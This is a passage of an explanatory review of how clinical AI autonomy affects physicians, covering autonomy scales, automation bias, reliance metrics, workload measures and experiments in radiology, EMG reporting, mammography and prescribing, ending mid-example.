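# How AI autonomy affects physicians' work: experiments on deference, error detection, workload and job satisfaction

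## AI autonomy, deference and how experiments measure them

Clinical AI is software that supplies part of a medical judgement, such as a finding on a scan, an estimate of risk, a draft report or a recommended drug. AI autonomy is how much of a task the software carries out or decides without waiting for the clinician. Autonomy is very low when a program runs only if a doctor asks it something, and high when a patient gets a result no doctor has looked at. Between these extremes, physicians and software share the work, and the quality of care depends partly on how physicians use the software's output. Human oversight means arrangements in which a person can check, change or stop what an AI does. Rules on oversight rest on the assumption that physicians can tell good output from bad. Researchers test this assumption by giving clinicians AI output with mistakes the researchers already know about.

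### One chest X-ray along the scale

A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss has a chest X-ray that shows a small, faint shadow in the right lung.

At the low end of the autonomy scale, the AI shows its result only on request. A radiologist reads the film first and consults the software if she is unsure about a shadow. Otherwise, the software has no influence on her report.

One step up, the software shows its advice unasked. An outline surrounds the shadow as soon as the film opens. The radiologist still decides everything and writes every word, but she never sees the film without the outline. (An experiment with a chatbot copilot in simulated consultations compared these two arrangements.)

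When software drafts the report, a radiologist's job changes from reading scans to something closer to proofreading. The software might write that there is a nodule in the right lung and that the rest is clear. She corrects the text and has to notice for herself anything it leaves out. First Read, an investigational product from Aidoc, drafts full reports from CT scans and chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

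The software may also propose a decision, say a CT scan within two weeks, which takes effect only once the radiologist approves it.

At the top of the scale, the AI decides alone, classifying a film as normal and issuing the report without a radiologist opening it. The smoker's film would take this route only if the software missed the shadow. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe a European-approved product from Oxipit that can report normal films by itself, although UK rules still require a human to sign the report. They also point out that a smoker with these symptoms may need a CT scan even if the film is correctly reported as normal, and that software that reads only the image has no access to the symptoms.

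Medicine has no standard scale of autonomy, although aviation does, as *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) notes. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes one of several competing scales. It has three levels, and the paper places no current system fully at the top one, where software would run everything from image quality checks to follow-up appointments. Narrower systems already work alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist rereading the images. It caught 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without disease.

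American billing codes use another scale. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which the association's code panel revised in May 2026, separates assistive software (it supplies data without interpreting them) from augmentative software (it derives a new measure, such as a risk score) and autonomous software (it draws a conclusion). The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software acts after giving the physician a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, it acts at once and continues until a physician intervenes. So "autonomous" can describe a tool that takes no action without a physician's approval. The important change comes at Level II, where the software goes ahead if the physician doesn't respond.

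### AI autonomy is not physician autonomy in reverse

Physician autonomy is how much control physicians keep over their clinical decisions and working methods. Physicians control several different things, so autonomy is not a fixed quantity that passes from doctor to machine. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with seven components. Four are clinical: control over which patients to accept, diagnosis and treatment, the evaluation of their care, and the work of other professionals. The other three are control over their choice of specialty and location, their earnings, and the nature and volume of their tasks.

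Software that signs off normal chest X-rays removes the radiologist's say over those films. It may also free hours for work she prefers, which increases her control over her tasks, provided the hospital does not fill the hours with more films. A low-autonomy tool can reduce her control even if it has no power over any patient's diagnosis. For example, if the hospital runs such a tool over last year's reports and lists every disagreement with her, she loses some control over how others evaluate her work. Physicians in the studies that Grosser and colleagues reviewed raised the possibility of AI as an auditing tool, while most of the seven hospital doctors whom Grosser (2026) interviewed in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* expected no loss of clinical autonomy.

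### Where the evidence comes from

In a lab-in-the-field experiment, members of the profession being studied do tasks like those in their jobs under controlled conditions. *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Autonomy on Physicians Work Outcomes in Healthcare* reports one in which physicians made diagnoses and wrote reports with explainable AI (XAI), which shows reasons or evidence for its output. The researchers varied how autonomous the AI was.

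In a chest X-ray experiment, for example, thirty radiologists might read the same 100 films on their usual kind of screen. The researchers know from biopsies or later scans what each film shows. They choose which films the AI gets wrong, and they randomly assign the radiologists to work with or without it. Any difference between the groups, beyond chance, then comes from the AI.

In an experimental session, no patient is harmed if a participant misses a nodule, no phone calls interrupt the reading, and one afternoon is too short for habits to form. Researchers also plant more AI errors than radiologists would see in practice, because an AI that erred on one film in 100 would give each radiologist only one chance to be misled for every 100 films read. Participants who keep seeing mistakes may become warier than they would be at work.

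Online vignette experiments, in which participants answer written patient cases, sacrifice more realism to include more people. Hundreds of people can answer the same case from home with identical information. But the text states, for example, that an X-ray shows a shadow, and finding the shadow is the hard part of reading an X-ray. Online participants are often not professionals. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human reliance on AI across many fields. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Doctors can also answer vignettes. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the model alone scored 92%.

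Trials on real patients measure the outcomes that matter most. MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. The trial also followed the women to count cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which a short reading experiment cannot do. But individual decisions are hard to study in such trials because cancers are rare, the AI's mistakes on them are rarer, and the correct answer may take years to appear. A higher detection rate does not show whether a particular radiologist followed the AI or would have recalled the same woman without it.

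### Following too much and following too little

Deference is adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it. It helps the patient when the advice is good. Automation bias is the harmful kind of dependence, in which people follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence or miss something because the system did not flag it. In an early definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

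The definition covers two types of error. A radiologist makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, for example by reporting a nodule where the AI has outlined a harmless crossing of blood vessels. She makes an omission error when she misses a real nodule that the AI did not mark. Omission errors are harder to guard against because the screen shows no advice to question.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured errors of omission and commission in an experiment on software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it. Omissions outnumbered commissions overall, but the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions, so the experiment does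 not establish that omissions are generally more common.

Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting correct AI advice. For example, a radiologist might dismiss the software's outline around a real nodule, perhaps because the software outlined three harmless vessels that morning. Telling physicians to trust the tool more makes automation bias worse if they follow all of its advice more often, so an experiment has to measure the two errors separately.

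### Two physicians who agree with the AI equally often

The obvious measure is concordance, the agreement between the clinician's answer and the AI's, whatever its cause, but it leaves out most of what one wants to know. In a hypothetical example, two physicians each judge 100 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with the AI's answer on screen. The AI is right on 80 films and wrong on 20.

| | Physician A | Physician B |
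|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI where it is right (80 films) | 76 | 64 |
| Agrees with the AI where it is wrong (20 films) | 4 | 16 |
| Total agreement | 80 | 80 |
| AI errors caught | 16 | 4 |
| Rate of following correct advice | 95% | 80% |
| Rate of following wrong advice | 20% | 80% |
| Gap | 75 points | 0 points |
| Correct final answers | 92 | 68 |

Both physicians have a concordance of 80%. Physician A, however, catches 16 of the 20 errors and ends with 92 correct answers, more than the AI alone. Physician B catches 4 and ends with 68, fewer than if she had always copied the AI. The gap between how often a physician agrees with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong captures this difference. For B the two rates are equal, so her agreement is no evidence that the AI is correct.

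*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory, a theory from psychology about picking out a signal from noise, to how people follow advice. The hit rate (HR) is how often a person follows correct advice, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they follow wrong advice. Discrimination, d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, where z converts a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve. Response bias, c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], measures a person's general tendency to reject advice (positive c) or take it (negative c). Physician B has a d′ of zero. Urging her to trust the AI either more or less would change c but would not make her better at spotting its errors.

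### Why agreement is not yet deference

B may not have deferred to the AI all 16 times she agreed with its wrong advice, because some films are misread by both people and software. Suppose colleagues of the same skill read those 20 films without AI and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of them. The AI's presence would then account for about 4 of B's 16 errors, an effect of about 20 percentage points, even though she agreed with 80% of the wrong advice.

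The smaller figure also needs careful interpretation. Without help, physicians like B would have read only 8 of the 20 films correctly, so wrong advice could do harm on only those 8, and it led to errors on half of them. This assumes that wrong advice never moved anyone towards the right answer. The benefit of correct advice should be adjusted in the same way. If the colleagues had read 60 of the other 80 films correctly without help, only 4 of B's 64 correct readings could be attributed to the AI's advice.

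Many published over-reliance rates include mistakes that people had already made before seeing the AI. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) explains that the usual measure counts a case as over-reliance whenever the final answer matches wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead considers only cases where the person's own recommendation differed from the AI's, and defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation in those cases.

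To apply this, researchers ask participants for an answer, show them the AI's advice and ask again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such a sequence. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, four of them medical, and found that people who disagreed with correct advice switched to it 34% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted their correct answer, they kept that answer 80% of the time and abandoned it 20% of the time. The gap is therefore 14 points (34 minus 20). Correct advice contradicted people's first answer in 21% of all cases, and wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer in 13%. People therefore got roughly 14 answers in every 100 wrong by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) and about 3 by following wrong advice.

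Those proportions may not hold for hospital software, because a radiologist who opens a finished draft hasn't already written down an answer that they have a reason to stand by. For drafts and for advice that is always on display, a separate group working without AI is a fairer baseline, but it shows only averages, so researchers cannot tell which of B's errors came from the AI.

Guo and colleagues raise a further objection to scoring advice simply as right or wrong, which is that following a source that is nearly always right is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They attribute part of the shortfall to following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to following it on the wrong cases. Telling physicians how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but to know when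 to follow it, they need information specific to the film they are reading.

### Measuring workload

Catching errors takes effort, and an arrangement that saves lives but exhausts radiologists may not last. Researchers usually measure this workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a higher rating means worse performance. In the original version, they also compare the items in all 15 possible pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each item is weighted by the number of times it was chosen. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, so ratings of 70, 10, 60, 65, 35 and 30 give a raw score of 45.

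The NASA-TLX measures how hard the work felt, not how long it took. A radiologist checking drafts may finish sooner but feel more strained, because any sentence could be wrong. Nash and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI that removes normal X-rays, which leaves radiologists with fewer films but a larger share of difficult ones. Trial reports often use "workload" to mean only the volume of work. MASAI's 44% reduction, for example, was in screen reading, and radiologists' NASA-TLX scores could rise or fall with such a reduction.

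## AI that takes over part of diagnosis and reporting

When software drafts reports and physicians correct them, any improvement in the reports may come from the software's accuracy, the physicians' corrections or a better reporting form. An experiment has to separate these effects.

### Giving an explainable AI more of the task

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Autonomy on Physicians Work Outcomes in Healthcare* (January 2025), Maximilian Grüning and eight co-authors argue that AI systems are no longer passive tools and can take on responsibility for parts of a task. In their experiment, an autonomous explainable AI improved physicians' objective performance and increased their intention to use the system, in both diagnosis and reporting. They conclude that reducing physicians' autonomy could improve work outcomes and medical care.

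*Closing the loop for AI-ready radiology* (Fuchs, Gonzalez, Frisch and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainable AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. It automatically fills in a report template that has 21 labels for where a clot might be. The radiologist sees the predicted probabilities and images of the relevant slices, and then completes the report. Showing the evidence was difficult because a coloured overlay became so dense at high probabilities that it hid the scan underneath, and heatmaps sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to clots.

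In this design, the finished report can be used to train the AI, which works well if radiologists correct the template carefully. But if a radiologist leaves a wrong entry in place because the AI put it there, the AI will be trained on its own mistake as if an expert had confirmed it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Technostress and Work Outcomes in Healthcare* (Grüning, Henkenjohann and colleagues, 2023) had already outlined a study very similar to the autonomy experiment, and four of that experiment's nine authors worked on it. The paper described the relationship between AI and physicians as one of power. It proposed to measure how different divisions of power affect technostress, which is stress caused by technology, and the psychological and behavioural consequences of that stress. Technostress can be negative, as when a radiologist feels that the software is rushing her, or positive, as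 when the same demand feels like a challenge that helps her work well.

By 2025 the term had changed from power to autonomy, and the findings in the abstract concern performance and intention to use, with no mention of technostress. Autonomy may still have affected stress. Physicians could perform better with an autonomous AI and intend to use it, yet find the work more stressful, and measures of performance and intention to use would not show this.

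### When less physician autonomy would improve care

Better performance with an autonomous AI supports the paper's conclusion for the software and cases tested. A very accurate AI can raise average performance even when physicians catch fewer of its mistakes, so whether the conclusion holds elsewhere depends heavily on how often the AI is right.

Suppose physicians classify 1,000 films as normal or abnormal with an AI that is right on 900 of them. When the AI only advises, the physicians follow 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They get 810 films right by following it and 70 by overruling it, for a total of 880. With a more autonomous version, they follow 95% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They now get 855 films right by following it and 30 by overruling it, for a total of 885. The physicians classify five more films correctly, but the number of AI errors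 that end up in reports rises from 30 to 70.

In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and physicians follow correct output at a rate *h* and wrong output at a rate *f*, then on questions with two possible answers

accuracy = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*).

More autonomy improves accuracy whenever *p* times the rise in *h* is larger than (1 − *p*) times the rise in *f*. If the AI is right 90% of the time, average accuracy falls only when the rise in physicians' likelihood of following wrong output is more than nine times the rise in their likelihood of following correct output. If the AI is right on 750 of the 1,000 films, the change in behaviour described above would reduce the number of correct reports from 850 to about 788.

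Radiologists do sometimes behave this way. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), those who saw explanations followed correct AI output more often but overruled wrong output less often, and they were more accurate overall than colleagues without explanations. So average performance alone cannot rule out a loss of error detection. Averages also give every mistake the same weight. In the hypothetical example, the 45 extra films that physicians got right by following the AI could all show harmless shadows, while the 40 extra AI errors they let through could include missed cancers.

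The conclusion could still be right. If an AI is reliably better than physicians at a particular task, patients may well benefit when physicians interfere less. But supporting that conclusion requires measuring the AI's accuracy on the hospital's own patients and what happens when the AI fails.

The second result, intention to use, is weaker evidence about physicians' working lives. A radiologist with 60 unread films might want a drafting tool so she can finish sooner, but still find proofreading duller than reading films, or worry more about what she has missed. Intention to use measures her attitude to the software, while job satisfaction also depends on her colleagues, her hours and how interesting the remaining work is.

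The conclusion is also about physician autonomy in general, although an experiment on diagnosis and reporting can change only part of it. Grosser and colleagues found reports of both harms and benefits from AI for most aspects of physician autonomy they examined. They also found that most studies addressed autonomy indirectly, often as a side issue in research on attitudes to AI, and they called for research based on real experience with AI systems instead of vignettes. A lab-in-the-field experiment partly meets this need because the physicians work with a system before giving their opinion of it.

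Another way to test the conclusion is to compare physicians who edit an AI's output with the AI working alone. If the AI alone does better, the physicians' edits make the reports worse on balance, and restricting their control would help on those cases. A study of chest X-rays and a trial of nerve and muscle tests had opposite results.

### Free text, templates and templates filled in by AI

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of eight people reporting chest X-rays from intensive care patients at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. Four were novices (two medical students and two residents early in their training), who had reported 75 chest X-rays each on average. The other four were residents who had completed their radiography training but were not yet board-certified, and had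 reported about 4,500 each.

Every reader reported the same 35 films in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In the first session, they typed free text, with keyboard shortcuts for stock phrases. In the second, they filled in a template with drop-down lists for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. In the third, the template was already filled in with a neural network's answers, and they could keep or change each one. The researchers told the readers that the AI was a work in progress, agreed with expert radiologists and could make mistakes.

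The researchers treated the majority vote of six expert radiologists as the correct answer. They measured agreement with it using weighted Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighting penalises an error of two grades, such as calling a severe finding mild, more heavily than an error of one grade.

| | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
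|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per film, all readers | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Seconds per film, novices | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Seconds per film, experienced residents | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Agreement with experts (κ), all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with experts (κ), novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with experts (κ), experienced residents | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Seconds looking at the film, novices | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
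| Seconds looking at the film, experienced residents | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Readers very willing to use it in clinical work | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The template saved far more time than the AI did. Readers were 51 seconds faster per film with an empty template than with free text, and 63 seconds faster when the AI filled in the template. For the experienced residents, the AI's additional saving was only about 5 seconds, which could be due to chance. Comparing AI drafts only with free text would have made the whole saving look like the AI's effect. The template may also save less time in everyday work, because the experimental version had no space for several findings included in the hospital's own form, such as collapsed lungs and bone abnormalities.

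The empty template made no significant difference to accuracy, but the AI clearly raised it, most of all for novices, who drew level with the experienced residents. Part of the novices' gain came from correcting a problem that the template had introduced. When writing free text, novices reported 196 findings that the experts considered absent. This number rose to 291 with the empty template and fell to 161 with the AI's entries.

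All the readers did the three sessions in the same order, so they had seen the films twice before they used the AI. Khoobi and colleagues point out that nobody told the readers the correct answers, that the sessions were at least two weeks apart and that accuracy did not change between the first and second sessions. This is a fairly good argument that memory did not produce the gain in accuracy. It is less convincing for speed, because the readers had already practised with the template for a full session before they used the AI's version of it.

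### What the eye movements add

Khoobi and colleagues conclude that structured reporting directs attention towards the image. Readers did spend a larger share of their looking time on the film, about 70% with the empty template compared with about 61% with free text, and the rest on the report. But their total looking time fell so much that they also spent fewer seconds on the film.

The drop was largest among the novices. They looked at each film for 28 seconds when they wrote free text and for 9 seconds when the AI had filled in the template, while the experienced residents' looking time barely changed. Nine seconds is still longer than the experienced residents needed, so the novices may have stopped searching inefficiently, or they may have glanced at the film only to confirm what was in the template. Khoobi and colleagues mention automation bias as a risk for this group. The difference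 in looking time between the empty and the AI-filled template was not statistically significant, as would be expected with only four novices.

Both templates also led readers to concentrate on the regions they needed to check for the listed findings. Readers tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and to everything outside the lungs and heart. They had little reason to look for a finding that wasn't on the list, such as a broken rib, which could cause omission errors with or without AI. The accuracy scores would not reveal these errors, because the experts had graded only the listed findings.

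### Edits that made the reports worse

On the same 35 films, the neural network alone reached a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the readers who edited its answers. The readers could have matched it by accepting every entry, but on balance their changes moved the reports away from the experts' verdict, which is under-reliance. After the session, six of the eight readers rated their trust in the AI as low. The warning that it was a work in progress probably contributed, as Khoobi and colleagues suggest.

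For these readers and films, the result supports the view that less physician control could improve performance. However, the readers were residents and students, and more experienced radiologists might have made better changes. The network was also trained on about 122,000 films from the same hospital, where radiologists had recorded their findings in a similar structured form. Some of its advantage may therefore come from matching how that hospital separates mild findings from moderate ones, which matters less to patients than spotting disease.

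The overall score also combines good and bad edits. A reader could lower it by changing ten correct "mild" grades to "moderate", even while removing a serious false finding from another film and preventing unnecessary treatment. The researchers did not plant errors or report separately how readers dealt with the entries that the AI got wrong. So the experiment shows that the readers rejected too much correct output, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

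Seven of the eight readers were very willing to use the AI-filled template in clinical work, even though six had little trust in the AI, so intention to use a tool doesn't necessarily indicate trust in it. Khoobi and colleagues describe the AI-filled template as the preferred mode, but its lead over the empty one was slim. All eight readers were very satisfied with the AI-filled template and seven with the empty one, while willingness to use and perceived efficiency slightly favoured the empty one. The readers seem to have liked the templates mainly because they replaced free text. The AI may have slightly reduced mental effort, since two readers found the empty template demanding and none said so of the AI-filled one.

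### Drafted reports in a working health system

Between November 2023 and April 2024, researchers at an academic health system followed radiologists who used a generative model in their normal workflow to draft reports for plain radiographs of the chest and other body parts. The researchers compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported with the model's help to 11,980 that they reported without it.

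Reporting took an average of 160 seconds with the model and 189 seconds without it, a saving of about 15%, or roughly 98 hours over the 11,980 radiographs. The AI in Aachen saved fewer seconds but a larger proportion of the time. However, the researchers did not assign radiographs to the two groups at random and matched them only by whether they showed the chest, so differences in how hard the radiographs were to read, or in who read them, could account for some of the gap.

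Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. This is reassuring about ordinary reports, but serious mistakes are rare, and a sample of 800 could easily miss a small increase in them. The reviewers also judged the finished reports, so their review shows that radiologists working with the model did about as well as radiologists alone. It does not show how many errors the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed.

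The researchers also tested the model as an alarm for unexpected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that needed treatment. Across 97,651 radiographs, it flagged 72.7% of these cases and raised a false alarm on about one in a thousand other films. With so few false alarms, it would rarely interrupt radiologists needlessly, and it could bring urgent films to their attention sooner. But it missed more than a quarter of the cases. If radiologists came to treat unflagged films as safe, they would make the omission errors that a lack of alerts encourages.

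### Nerve and muscle reports that needed heavy editing

Drafts are less helpful when they are often wrong. Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, tested AI drafts at an outpatient nerve and muscle clinic in Israel. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, and nerve conduction studies measure how well nerves carry signals. Physicians use tables of these measurements to diagnose problems such as a trapped nerve in the wrist or a damaged nerve root in the spine.

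The researchers randomly assigned 200 patients to a report that a physician wrote alone or one that AI drafted and a physician revised. Three physicians, with an average of 16.6 years of EMG experience, switched between the two groups every day, so differences in their skill could not easily distort the comparison. The software consisted of several copies of a GPT-4o-class language model, each with its own role. They used a textbook, standard reference values and the patient's medical history, and exchanged messages until they agreed on a draft.

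Three other specialists scored the reports without being told who or what had written them. Half the score was for capturing the test findings and half for the diagnosis, with a heavy penalty for calling a normal test abnormal or the reverse. Physicians averaged 0.94 out of 1 both with and without AI, while the unrevised AI drafts scored 0.70.

The physicians' control was clearly valuable here, because they brought drafts that were much worse than their own reports up to their usual standard. They also cut the average length from 205 words to 93. Unaided reports already scored 0.94, so the AI had little room to improve quality, and its main possible benefit was to save work.

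In a survey at the end of the trial, the physicians gave the AI low ratings of 1.7 out of 5 for reducing workload, 1.7 for ease of use and 2.0 for efficiency. They complained that it interrupted their workflow and that its output was hard to interpret, though their trust in its suggestions was moderate, at 3.7 out of 5. With only three physicians, these averages describe a few people's experience of one tool. In Aachen, by contrast, most readers had little trust in the AI but wanted to use it anyway. One possible reason is that a dropdown entry takes a second to change, while a draft of 200 words has to be read, checked against the measurements and cut down. An experienced physician who would have written 77 words may find it quicker to start from scratch.

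Physicians who revised an AI draft also made more recommendations, such as suggestions for further steps, than physicians working alone (0.5 versus 0.09 per report). The drafts themselves contained 3.5 each. The physicians who revised them removed all the recommendations that the specialists considered irrelevant, but kept some that they would probably not have thought of adding. The quality score was the same in both groups and so did not reflect the extra recommendations, which might help patients or merely lengthen the reports.

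The 0.70 for the AI alone is less certain than the other scores because the three specialists agreed well on the physicians' reports but much less on the AI's. The AI's long drafts, full of recommendations, may also have been easy to recognise as machine-written. The model is now old, and a current system would probably write better drafts that need less correction, but better drafts alone would not stop the interruptions.

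Gorenshtein and colleagues suggest that the AI could still reduce workload by handling routine tests so that physicians can concentrate on complex cases. This would give the AI more autonomy, and the trial's results are a reason for caution. In the group with AI, the software correctly recognised 70 of the 75 abnormal tests and 23 of the 25 normal ones, so 5 of the 28 tests it classified as normal were actually abnormal. If the clinic had let it sign off those 28 tests without a physician's review, nearly one in five of the patients it cleared would have received a wrong result. The proportion would be lower in a clinic where fewer patients have abnormal tests, but at this one about three-quarters did.

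## Doctors given wrong AI classifications, with and without feedback

The researchers in Aachen and Israel tested AI that made its own mistakes, so they could not choose which errors physicians would face. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately included wrong AI advice. Sánchez considers their result the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

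### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Its main categories run from 1 (normal) to 5 (almost certainly cancer), and the choice between them can decide whether a woman has a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The years of experience below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

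| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, and experience made a clear difference only when they were wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

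The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions instead of using a real system, which let them choose how often the suggestions were wrong and on which mammograms. The drawback, as Sánchez points out, is that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a deployed tool.

The study also had no readings without AI for comparison, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories are easy to confuse, so the wrong suggestions probably caused only part of the inexperienced radiologists' 80% error rate.

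The high rate of AI errors exaggerates the overall harm, because accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, but 79% if 1% were. Its effect on how often radiologists follow a wrong suggestion is harder to predict, because the ten correct suggestions and the absence of real patients may have offset any wariness that frequent mistakes caused. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the effect in routine screening.

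Whether 30% is unrealistic depends on the kind of error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations, found that missed cancers made up 0.02% to 0.12% of results, depending on the threshold at which the AI raised an alarm, while false alarms made up 11% to 72%.

### Mammography with a real AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied how ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, used a commercial AI product. The readers read 60 cases unaided, then read them again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases in which it raised a false alarm.

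On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The comparison with unaided reading makes it much more likely that the AI caused these omission errors. But on the AI's false alarms, the readers correctly cleared more cases with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

Both changes would occur if the readers became more reluctant to recall women when using the AI. The software scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without the AI, and two did with it. But all the readers worked without AI first, so some other change between the two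 sessions could also have contributed.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study in which researchers changed 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. The six radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Although errors of one category are plausible enough to be hard to spot, these radiologists seem to have resisted them more often than those in the 2023 experiment did, but the samples are too small to determine why.

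An earlier experiment suggests that the content of advice matters more than whether it is labelled as coming from an AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, yet wrong advice lowered accuracy to a similar extent whatever its label. About 28% of radiologists diagnosed both cases with wrong advice correctly, and another 28% got both wrong.

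### False labels and a drug that worked equally well for everyone

A screening radiologist may wait years to learn that a reading was wrong, but a physician who prescribes a drug often finds out sooner whether the patient recovers. The physician could then notice from the results when an AI's advice is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians do this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

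The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research studies. After people who failed attention checks were excluded, the first experiment had 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience, and the second had 118 with an average of 11 years. All said they worked as doctors, but nobody checked their licences.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and chose whether to give each one a drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician saw each patient's label before choosing and learned immediately afterwards whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

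The labels were false because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Vinas and colleagues used the difference between the recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: ineffective drug |
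|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when prescribing, and after 60 patients they still believed that the drug worked better in the group the AI had favoured. In the first experiment, the drug was effective. At the average rates, each physician gave it to about ten fewer patients in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other, so about five fewer of them recovered. In the second experiment, the physicians also concluded that a useless drug worked.

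### How following the labels distorts the evidence

The physicians' own choices determined what evidence they saw. Consider a physician in the first experiment who prescribes at the average rates:

1. She gives the drug to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 19 of those 27 recover. Of the three she leaves untreated, perhaps one recovers.
2. She gives the drug to 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and about 12 of them recover. Of the 13 she leaves untreated, about three recover.
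3. In total, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group and 48% of the "low sensitivity" group recover.

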